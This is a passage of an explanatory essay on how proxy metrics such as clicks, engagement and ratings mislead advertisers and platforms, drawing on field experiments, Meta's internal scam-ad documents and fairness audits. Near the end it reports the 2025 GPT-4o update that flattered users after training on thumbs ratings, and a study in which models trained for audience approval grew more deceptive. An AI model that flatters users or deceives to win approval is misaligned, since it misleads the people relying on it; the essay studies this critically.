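Models trained on site visits predicted purchases better than models trained on purchases, probably because purchases are so rare. Almost half the campaigns had fewer than one purchase per million impressions, and a model trained on a handful of buyers mostly learns their peculiarities. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so it is about 20% for 25 purchases and 2% for 2,500 visits. Visitors differ systematically from buyers, but training on visits can still give better predictions if that difference causes less error than having so few purchases to learn from. Site visits no longer seemed to have an advantage in the four campaigns with hundreds of purchases, but four campaigns are too few to be sure.

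Clicks are also much more common than purchases, so a shortage of data does not explain why clicks are a poor proxy. In 42 of the 58 campaigns, nobody who clicked bought anything, although with such low rates this could be chance. Dalessandro and colleagues suggest that a small group of people make many of the clicks and that some clicks are fraudulent. They also suspect, but did not test, that years of judging ads by clicks had encouraged designs that attract the wrong people, which would be an industry-wide example of Goodhart's law.

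The study measured purchases that followed an ad, whether or not the ad caused them. It argues that the findings extend to incremental purchases because people visit a brand's site with or without seeing an ad, so visits can help estimate both chances in the formula. Clicks can't help estimate the chance of a purchase without the ad, since nobody can click on an ad they haven't seen.

The argument is more convincing against clicks than for site visits. Suppose an ad raises a regular customer's chance of buying from 4.9% to 5.0%, and a newcomer's from 0.2% to 1.0%. A model that predicts purchases ranks the regular first, though the ad raises the newcomer's chance by eight times as much. Estimating each customer's chance with and without the ad, then ranking by the difference, would put the newcomer first. But if the regular's chance with the ad were estimated at 6.0% instead of 5.0%, the regular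 would come first again.

### What happened when eBay switched its ads off

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments at the online marketplace eBay that provided the missing comparison. eBay had been paying search engines to show its ads both to people who searched for its name and to people who searched for products without naming it.

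For searches that included its name, eBay stopped its ads on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine and kept them on Google for comparison. Nearly all the visitors it would have paid for came through the unpaid links instead, and the ads had no measurable short-term benefit. For other searches, eBay stopped its ads in a sample of US regions and kept them elsewhere. Sales in the regions without ads hardly changed.

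The ads persuaded new and infrequent users to buy more. Frequent users bought as much without them, but their clicks accounted for most of the cost, so the average return was negative. Estimates made without an experiment had put the returns far higher, because people who click on search ads often already intend to buy.

Ads can bring in new sales and still lose money. In an invented example, a company pays 50 cents a click for 900 clicks by frequent customers, who buy nothing extra, and 100 clicks by newcomers, who make five extra purchases between them, worth $20 each. It spends $500 and gains $100. If it could show the ads only to newcomers, it would spend $50 and still gain $100.

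Blake and colleagues studied eBay, a company that almost everybody already knew. A new shop has few regular customers to waste advertising money on, so its results may look more like eBay's results for new customers. A company might also lose more by withdrawing its ads if its rivals advertise on searches for its name.

An advertiser that wants only new customers may not get them. Firms that use programmatic advertising outsource the bidding for impressions to ad platforms. *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising* (Frick, Belo and Telang, 2023) points out that these firms want to reach people who respond to ads, while the platforms usually earn more by reaching people who are likely to buy.

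Paying for purchases instead of clicks does not align the platform's interests with the advertiser's, as the regular customer and the newcomer from the earlier example show. If the advertiser pays $10 for every purchase that follows an ad, the platform can expect 50 cents from showing it to the regular and 10 cents from showing it to the newcomer. If each sale is worth $20 to the advertiser, the extra purchases the ad causes are worth 2 cents for the regular and 16 cents for the newcomer. The advertiser therefore loses 48 cents on the regular and gains 6 cents on the newcomer, but the platform has good reason to pick the regular.

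### How Google measured ad blindness

A platform earns money from a click even if the advertiser gets nothing for it, so the platform's losses come later and partly from how its users respond. People who have seen many poor ads may stop looking at ads, which the industry calls ad blindness. Good ads can have the opposite effect, called sightedness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured both effects among users of Google search in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

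A slow change in users' habits can be hard to detect with the obvious experiment, which is to show one group more ads than another for several months and watch whether the difference in clicks shrinks. The extra ads have a large immediate effect on clicks, and shifts in this effect with the season and with other updates to the system can easily hide the slow change.

The Google team therefore added a final period in which both groups saw the same ads, so that any difference in click rates would come from the ads they had seen before. For example, if people who had seen extra ads for three months now clicked on 4.8% of ads, and the others on 5.0%, the extra ads must have reduced their willingness to click by 4%.

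To avoid waiting months for any result, the team also devised a comparison that can be made every day. One group gets the extra ads throughout. Each day, the system draws a new random group from a large pool of people who otherwise see the usual number of ads, and gives them the extra ads for that day only. Both groups see the same kind of page that day but have different histories, so the difference between them shows what the first group has learned so far. The method is called the cookie cookie-day comparison because the units in these experiments are cookies, small files that identify a browser.

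The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten. Such a curve can be written as

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ is a number of days that sets the speed of learning. If τ were 60, people would have made about 78% of the final change after 90 days, so a measured fall of 7.8% would imply a final fall of about 10%.

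Suppose the extra ads raise revenue by 6% before users change their behavior, and that neither prices nor the number of searches change. After a week, users have made only 11% of their final change, and a test would show revenue up by 4.8%. In the long run, revenue falls to 1.06 × 0.90 = 0.954 of its original level, a loss of 4.6%. A team that relied on the one-week test would adopt a change that costs the company money.

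Hohnhold and colleagues also built models that predict the final change from measures available straight away. They found that the relevance of the ads people had seen and the quality of the pages those ads led to mattered most. They had few data points because each one was a study of about three months. The models worked for a fairly wide class of changes to the ads system, but the effects of changes to the page's look were much harder to predict.

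Google acted on these findings. In 2011 it changed its auction ranking to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, giving more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. Over two years it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business. They write that the idea that more ads bring in more money is misguided over the long run, though short tests might support it.

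*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, warns that unstable cookies and biased samples can distort experiments this long. Someone who deletes her cookies looks like a new user, and someone who stops using a service no longer counts toward its click rates. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality reliably predicted the changes they measured, which would be surprising if those changes only reflected which cookies survived.

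The Microsoft work also gives an example in which the short-term figure is misleading. If a search engine's results get worse, people have to search more often, so its share of all searches rises for a while before users start to leave.

Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, measured how much ads drive listeners away. They divided almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, a music service, into nine groups and kept each group at its own level of advertising for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. People who heard more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to still be listening in the final month. The effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. If learning on Google continued similarly, three-month studies might miss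 part of it, although search ads interrupt people less than ads between songs do.

### Training a proxy on its estimated effect

Google's team looked for short-term measures that predict long-term results. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, instead try to train a system to optimise causal effects directly. DCEO (direct causal effect optimisation) is a ranking method for product search at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group. Its objective is the value of what a user buys over four days, but the search system ranks individual products, and nobody can say how much one product on one page contributed to that total.

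DCEO therefore builds a proxy score for each product from 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or the chance that a click leads to a large purchase. A model chooses the predictions' weights separately for each user and search. A user's proxy metric is the average score of the products she sees in a day, adjusted to a standard 100 impressions.

The adjustment matters because ranking affects how much people browse. If the system shows a smaller share of products that people dislike, they may stay longer, see more products and end up with more dislikes in total.

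The relative causal effect is the proportional rise in four-day spending that follows from a given proportional rise in the proxy metric:

relative causal effect = (average spending with the proxy 5% higher − average spending now) ÷ average spending now

If users spend 100 yuan on average and a 5% higher proxy would raise that to 102.2 yuan, the relative causal effect is 0.022. If it would raise spending to 105.3 yuan, the effect is 0.053. A second model, called the critic, estimates spending with and without the increase. It learns from past records to predict a user's spending from her characteristics and proxy metric.

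A proxy trained to be high when predicted spending was high had a relative causal effect of 0.022. Training it on the difference between the critic's two predictions raised the effect to 0.031, and also adding a second training goal raised it to 0.053. The second goal compares pairs of users after adjusting for their characteristics and rewards a higher proxy for the user who spent more.

These figures are less clearly causal than the name suggests. The second goal, which rewards an adjusted correlation, reached 0.048 on its own. The critic also learns from records in which nobody varied the proxy at random. A shopper who intends to buy a phone today may search more precisely, see products with higher scores and then spend more, and the critic could attribute her spending to the scores rather than to her intention. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such unrecorded differences can bias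 the estimate, and propose varying the strength of the score at random in future.

A 41-day test on live users compared the whole system, DCEO, with a control group scored by a more conventional proxy for sales value, which multiplies the chance of a click by the chance of a purchase after it and by the expected price. DCEO raised sales value by 0.36%, clicks by 0.36% and purchases by 0.12% relative to the control group.

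The paper gives no margins of error for these gains, so it is hard to judge how much of a 0.36% rise might be due to chance. The test also did not include the version trained on association, so it cannot show that the causal training produced the gain. It measured sales, not profit, and lasted only 41 days, compared with Pandora's 21 months.

The system gave the chance of a click an average weight of 0.40 for four-day spending, the largest of the 17 weights, and 0.33 for one-day spending. The researchers think that letting people explore is worthwhile over a longer period. These were clicks on products by people who were already shopping, so they are probably a better sign of interest than clicks on a banner beside a news story.

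### When clicks are good enough

One argument for using clicks is that the alternatives are slow and expensive. A click arrives within seconds and costs nothing extra to record, while a purchase may come days later, in a shop, or on another device. An advertiser in one of Dalessandro's rarer categories would have to show tens or hundreds of millions of ads to collect just 100 purchases for training a model.

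Measuring effects takes even more data. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a 5% rise in a click rate of 2% requires about 310,000 people in each of two groups, while a 5% rise in a purchase rate of 0.1% requires about 6.4 million in each. Profit is noisier still, because some customers spend far more than others, and a small advertiser may never reach enough people to find out whether its ads pay.

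The defence of clicks as a metric holds when clicks are a step towards another goal and the later steps stay the same. If a shop changes only the time of day its ad appears, and roughly the same kind of people click and buy at the same rate as before, more clicks mean more sales. Clicks are also useful for discarding ads that get almost no response. Even in these cases, somebody has to check from time to time that clickers still buy and that they would not have bought without the ad.

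Advertisers need more than frequency to justify targeting by clicks, because other measures are frequent too. Site visits gave m6d's models plenty of training data and also identified buyers, so an advertiser who can record visits has little reason to use clicks instead.

The defence fails when the change being tested affects who clicks or why, as a new design or audience often does. It also fails when most people who click would have come anyway. An advertiser can check this by occasionally running an experiment with the ads switched off, and can use clicks with a correction between experiments. If the experiment shows that ads caused only 2 of every 10 purchases by people who clicked, and a sale is worth $20, then a click that leads to a purchase 10% of the time is worth 40 cents, not $2. The correction holds until the customers, the ads or the way the platform chooses which ads to show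 changes.

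## Clicks and users' interests: scams, regretted use and flattery

A company can test whether its ads are profitable by switching them off for a while and watching its sales. Nobody runs a similar test of whether the ads benefit the people who see them. Platforms mostly observe what people do, so they can mistake a deceived person's click for interest, and compulsive scrolling for enjoyment.

### Sellers who study the score

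In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, someone with their own goals works out what a measure rewards and supplies it. In the earlier example, one ad in 1,000 was a trick, and a platform choosing from ten ads picked a trick only 1% of the time. But if tricks keep winning, sellers will make more of them. Once one ad in ten is a trick, a platform choosing from ten ads picks a trick 65% of the time, so choosing from fewer ads no longer gives much protection.

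Fraudsters also have an advantage when bidding for ads. Suppose a shop sells running shoes for $50 and spends $40 to supply them, so it can pay up to $10 in advertising for each sale. A fraudster who takes $50 and sends nothing can pay up to $50. If the two ads persuade the same share of viewers to buy, the fraudster can bid five times as much for the same impression.

Internal Meta documents provide evidence of how this works on a real platform. Jeff Horwitz of the news agency Reuters described them in an article in November 2025, and he published more articles that December, some with Engen Tham. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles.

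Scammers fit their ads to the platform's rules as well as to its score. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest, according to an internal presentation, “violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter.” They included ads for fake concert tickets, offers of 80% off a designer brand, and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies.

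Horwitz also tested the system with ads that asked people if they wanted to earn 10% a week, which is more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ tool offered ten AI-generated variants, one of which began “Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?” It suggested that he approve them all so the platform could try each one and spend his money on those that performed best. He declined and ran his own version, which reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries.

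Such a tool does part of a fraudster's work, because it looks for the wording that gets the most response, whether or not it is true. It could also lead an honest seller to run a misleading ad. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has talked about generating 4,000 versions of an ad and testing which works best. If one version in 1,000 misled people and got more clicks than any honest one, a test of 4,000 would pick a misleading version about 98% of the time.

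### What Reuters found in Meta's documents

Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In a narrower estimate, Meta said it showed "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or roughly $1.28 per thousand showings. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected one.

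Meta's systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, the company bans an advertiser only if this probability is at least 95%. Such a threshold puts a price on mistakes. Let p be the probability of fraud, and suppose that leaving a fraudster in place costs 1 unit and banning an honest firm costs k units. A ban lowers the expected cost when

p > (1 − p) × k

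so a threshold of 0.95 is right if k is 19. Among 100 advertisers who each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, the rule leaves about 90 fraudsters in place to spare 10 honest firms. There is a case for caution, since a wrongly banned small business may lose its main source of customers. But the company treated big spenders more cautiously still. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and it let some high-spending accounts collect more than 500.

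Meta makes suspected scam advertisers below the threshold pay more to win an auction, a form of the quality penalty described earlier. Stone said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, the higher prices did not make up for the lost ad sales.

According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are also likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match ads to people's interests. The auction makes this hard to avoid. Suppose a scammer bids $1 a click for an investment ad, competing against an honest ad that scores $30 per thousand impressions. If a person has a 1% predicted chance of clicking, the scam ad scores $10 and loses. If the person has clicked on similar ads before, the prediction may be 4%, so the scam ad scores $40 and wins. An $8 penalty changes neither result. It protects only people whose predicted click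 rate is between 3% and 3.8%, which leaves out those most likely to fall for the scam.

Meta also used a guardrail metric, a measure that a company keeps within a set limit but doesn't maximise, to protect its revenue from the team that vetted suspicious advertisers. According to a document from February 2025, that team could take no action in the first half of the year that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking legitimate ads counted towards the limit. A guardrail metric could also be used to protect users from a team that pursues revenue.

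According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, so even a team that made no mistakes could have removed only about 4% of that income. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge had told staff, “We have specific revenue guardrails.”

The document with the $3.5 billion figure says the sum almost certainly exceeds the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam ads. Elsewhere, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. It planned to gradually reduce the combined share of revenue that came from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. One document says the leadership had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

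Meta's record with Chinese advertisers, who reach customers abroad, suggests that it could have moved faster. In 2024 about 19% of its revenue from them came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

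Measures of enforcement can fail in the same way as measures of interest. Regulators in Japan judged Meta partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads, for scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They wrote that they wanted to make such ads “not findable” for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone replied that Meta removes these ads from its platforms as well as from the library, which is a benefit. Even so, once staff had cleaned up the results of those searches, regulators could no longer learn much from them about the remaining ads.

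Stone's evidence of progress has a similar weakness. He cited a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months and the removal of more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Removals can rise because scammers submit more ads, and reports can fall because users stop expecting a response. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports of fraudulent messages a week, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

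### Lawsuits and regulators

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. Its complaint repeatedly cites the Reuters article, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta trouble*. The Consumer Federation of America followed in April 2026 with a class action that Lennett (2026) describes in *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*. Santa Clara County in California sued in May. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to do so, according to Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*. Meta calls the Rhode Island suit unfounded.

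Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for what third parties publish, so a central question in these cases is whether Meta merely carries the ads. The plaintiffs argue that Meta's AI tools help write the ads and its algorithms choose the victims. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, one judge found that, if the allegations were true, Meta had played too large a part in creating the ads to claim this protection.

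That case later failed because federal securities law overrode the claims. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed two proposed class actions over losses of nearly $30 million on the same ground. A consumer-protection claim like Rhode Island's may avoid that obstacle, but the state still has to prove that Meta did more than publish the ads. Michael Yelnosky, a law professor quoted in Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*, says a court will have to decide this.

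The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that millions of scam ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) adds that Meta had named scam ads as a risk in four annual reports in a row while the risk stayed much the same. In the Commission's view, Meta had also failed to adapt its defences to fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk.

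Stone wrote, “We flat out reject this,” and said Meta had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the maximum fine would be about $9.9 billion, roughly ten times the penalties the company had anticipated.

A large enough fine can change what a company does. Taiwan ordered Meta to verify every advertiser's identity and set a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and the company complied. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads then fell by 96%, though the government had also begun scanning ads itself. Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. But the company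 showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, and Reuters quotes a document acknowledging that the harm moved there along with the revenue.

### When time spent rises and welfare falls

People's behaviour can fail to reflect their interests even when nobody deceives them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with inconsistent preferences, whose impulsive self often makes choices that her reflective self would not. The platform aims to make her happy but observes only her engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks and time spent.

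A simplified version with invented figures shows the difficulty. The reflective self decides whether to open a video app. After each video, the impulsive self goes on to the next with probability p, so a session lasts 1 ÷ (1 − p) videos on average. On reflection, the first video is worth 3 points to her and each later one is worth 80% of the one before. Each video also uses time that she could have spent on something worth 1 point. Her expected gain from a session is

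net benefit = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.8p) − 1 ÷ (1 − p)

| Chance of going on (p) | Videos per session | Value of the videos | Value of the time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 4 | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10.7 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 12.5 | 20 | −7.5 |

Making the app harder to put down helps her at first, because she would otherwise have left while the videos were still worth watching. But from 75% to 90%, her average session grows from 4 videos to 10 while her net benefit falls from 3.5 to 0.7. At 95%, the app would do her so much harm that her reflective self would stop opening it.

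Her net benefit reaches zero at an average of 11 videos. Up to that point, every change that lengthens sessions looks like a success, but just beyond it she stops watching. In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, platform changes likewise raise engagement steadily until users abruptly go "cold turkey". The fear of losing her gives the platform a reason to stop at 11 videos, but by then the app is worth nothing to her. Real users would quit at different points, so the platform would lose them gradually and might blame something other than the longer sessions.

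Longer sessions are sometimes a good sign. Suppose the platform raises p from 90% to 92%, which lengthens the average session from 10 videos to 12.5. Her net benefit rises from 0.7 to 11.3 if the platform does this by finding more varied videos, each worth 95% of the one before, but falls to −1.1 if it only starts the next video sooner. Average session length is the same in both cases, so a platform that looks only at time spent cannot tell them apart until she leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise find that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the content changes.

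Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that prediction itself favours impulsive reactions over considered judgments, because fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent, and so easier for a model to learn. Milli and colleagues' formula for choosing weights adds to this effect, because it can give a predictable reaction a large weight even when the designer cares only about the user.

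Lerman offers a framework, not a new experiment, and grants that the effect of social media on mental health is still in dispute. She discusses an older experiment, MusicLab, which shows that counts of behaviour may be a poor measure of quality. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but they varied widely between identical groups, and quality predicted popularity poorly. Early downloads had moved some songs to where later listeners would see them.

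Regulators have begun to treat the design of feeds as a risk in itself. In July 2026, the European Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations “less engagement-oriented”, but considers the legal basis contestable. In the simplified model, turning off autoplay lowers p. This helps a user who continues 90% of the time, and slightly harms one who continues 50% of the time unless she turns autoplay back on.

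### What it takes to retrain a feed

A user who regrets what she watches could try to teach the algorithm by refusing the videos that tempt her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how far ahead she has to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, her reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and her impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm infers what kind of user she is from her choices and recommends whatever it expects to bring the most engagement.

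Suppose a user watches a tempting video for 10 minutes on average once she opens it, and a rewarding one for 4. If she always opens rewarding videos, an algorithm that maximizes watch time will recommend tempting ones unless she opens them less than 40% of the time, since 40% of 10 minutes is 4 minutes. When she refuses a tempting video, she loses the value it would have had to her. Suppose that value is 1 point, a rewarding video is worth 3, and the algorithm switches to rewarding videos after ten refusals. Over the next 12 recommendations, she gets 6 points by refusing tempting videos and 12 by giving in. Over 20, she gets 30 by refusing and 20 by giving in. She breaks even at 15 recommendations.

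Shirali shows that each kind of user with inconsistent preferences has a critical horizon of this sort. A user who looks far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while one who doesn't ends up serving its objective. If most users really do want the tempting videos, the algorithm initially predicts that every user does, so one who doesn't has to do more to distinguish herself.

A small button can reduce the burden, even though pressing it takes effort and brings no direct benefit. People who like the tempting videos have no reason to press it, so a press is strong evidence that a user doesn't like them. If three presses are enough to change what the algorithm recommends, and she loses 0.2 points with each press while she goes on watching, signalling her real preferences leaves her better off within four recommendations instead of sixteen.

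The model assumes that the algorithm has already learned users' strategies from its large store of data, and that a user's interests stay fixed during a session. Shirali cites earlier studies which found that people behave strategically when they use recommendation systems. Researchers would still need to measure how far ahead real users look, and whether that is far enough for any actual feed. The benefit would also disappear if a platform ignored its own “not interested” button.

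### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Asking users about individual posts is a direct way to find out whether a feed serves them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a preregistered audit published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first posts from each person's ordinary, algorithmically ranked feed and the posts that person would have seen at that moment in a newest-first feed. The users then answered questions about both sets, including how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

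Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Readers said the algorithm's choices made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred its selection as a whole, but did not prefer the political posts it picked.

Lerman cites this work as showing that optimising for engagement can amplify divisive content while reducing user satisfaction. The audit supports the claim about divisive content well, but the claim about satisfaction holds better for politics than for the whole feed, where the algorithm did somewhat better than chronological order. But a chronological feed is a modest standard to beat, since it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

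Milli, Carroll and colleagues then re-ranked the posts by how much each user said she wanted to see them. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility. But people also tended to ask for posts they agreed with, so the new ranking showed fewer posts from the other side and may have reinforced existing beliefs. Stated preferences are a better proxy than clicks for what users want, but they still leave out things users would rather not hear and might benefit from knowing.

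The audit covers only the top of the feed at single moments, so it does not measure how months of such posts affect a person. Nobody used the re-ranked feed day to day. The percentages also describe the ranking of early 2023, which the company has since changed.

### Flattery in language models

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is a signal much like a click. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that praised users excessively and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

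A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from users' ratings, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they have 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins whenever ratings have more than a third of the weight, so somebody who tested only smaller weights would have seen the honest answer win every time.

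OpenAI's checks before the release also relied on proxies. Standard tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good results, and later called that the wrong decision. None of the tests that could block a release measured flattery. OpenAI's explanation is its own account of its mistake and doesn't show how much each change contributed, so it supports the claim that ratings played a part, but not that they were the sole cause.

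A training process that reinforces whatever people rate highly is enough to produce flattery, so the model in this episode need not have tried to deceive anyone. Gao and colleagues use the term adversarial Goodhart for a different case, in which the model being trained actively manipulates the proxy. In 2022 they thought their own models were too weak to do that.

In their 2025 paper *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou tested what happens when language models compete for approval. They trained two small open models, versions of Qwen and Llama with 8 billion weights each, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of people with different backgrounds and chose between competing texts. They then trained the two models on the winning texts and, in one method, also on the audience's stated reasons. The table gives their main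 results.

| Task | Gain with the audience | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models became less truthful despite instructions to stick to the facts. However, all the percentages are relative. A rise of 188.6% takes a rate of 2% to about 5.8%, so most posts could still be accurate. The buyers, voters and readers were simulated, and a language model also judged which texts were deceptive. Real customers can learn that a seller lies and go elsewhere, but the simulated ones could not. The experiment shows that such training can reward deception, but not how much it would do so with human audiences.

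Google places ads in and around the AI-written answers in its search results, and in February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Anthropic said that month that its chatbot Claude would carry none. OpenAI says that it labels ads and keeps them separate from answers, that they do not influence what ChatGPT says, that advertisers cannot see conversations, and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Those commitments concern the answers and the length of use, but an operator still needs some score to choose between ads. The way an operator is paid can also distort a chatbot that carries no ads. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose operator earns more from longer conversations. It keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if that delays their progress.

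## Fairness: who sees the ad, and what happened when fairness became a metric

Surveys and complaints come from people who saw an ad. Someone who never saw an ad for a warehouse job cannot report that she missed it, so researchers have had to buy ads themselves and look at who received them. They study ad delivery, which is how the platform chooses who sees an ad from among the people the advertiser allows. Delivery can be very uneven even when the advertiser allows everybody, because other advertisers may pay more to reach one group, or the system may predict that one group is less likely to respond.

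### When one group costs more to reach

Suppose a job ad bids 75 cents a click, and men and women both click on it 2% of the time. The ad scores $15 per thousand impressions for both. Other advertisers want to reach women more than men, so the best competing ad scores $18 for a woman and $12 for a man. The job ad therefore wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, even though the click predictions are perfect, the same rule applies to every ad, and the employer doesn't want to exclude anyone.

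The employer could win both kinds of auction by bidding more than 90 cents. If the winner pays the runner-up's score, a budget of $180 then buys 15,000 impressions for men alone, or 6,000 for each group. The even split gives the employer a fifth fewer impressions and, since both groups click equally often, a fifth fewer clicks.

The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found this pattern in a real campaign, described in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019). They ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and set it to reach men and women alike. Over 20% more men than women saw it, and the gap was widest among people in their main working years. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest does not explain the gap. Ad price data showed that advertisers pay a premium to reach younger women. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the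 individual auctions, but the prices fit the pattern well, and the two economists found similar results on other large platforms.

Meta bans employers from choosing the audience for a job ad by gender. This stops them from excluding women, but it also stops them from bidding more to reach women in a second, women-only campaign.

### When the system predicts who will respond

A small difference in predicted interest can have the same effect as a difference in price. Suppose the job ad still bids 75 cents, the model predicts a click rate of 2.2% for men and 1.8% for women, and the best rival ad scores $15 for everyone. The job ad scores $16.50 for men and $13.50 for women, so again only men see it. If everyone in an audience with equal numbers of men and women saw the ad, 45% of the people who clicked would be women.

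In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how an ad's content affects who sees it. They ran several Facebook ads at once with the same target audience and budget, changing only the text or picture. More than three-quarters of the people shown a bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90% of those shown a cosmetics ad were women.

Viewers' own clicks might have caused the uneven delivery, so the researchers made some pictures almost completely transparent. A person saw a blank square, but software could still detect the image. Delivery was about as uneven as before. People could not have reacted differently to pictures they couldn't see, so the platform must have analyzed the images and predicted who would respond.

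The researchers also advertised real types of jobs and housing. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so they uploaded lists of voters with Black people from some regions and white people from others, then inferred viewers' race from their region. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Some ads for homes for sale reached an audience that was 75% white, while rental ads reached a more racially balanced one.

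The daily budget also affected who saw the ad. At the smallest budgets, men made up over 55% of the audience for an otherwise identical ad, and at the largest, under 45%. Price may explain this, because a small budget can be spent entirely on the cheapest impressions, while a large one must also cover more expensive ones once those run out.

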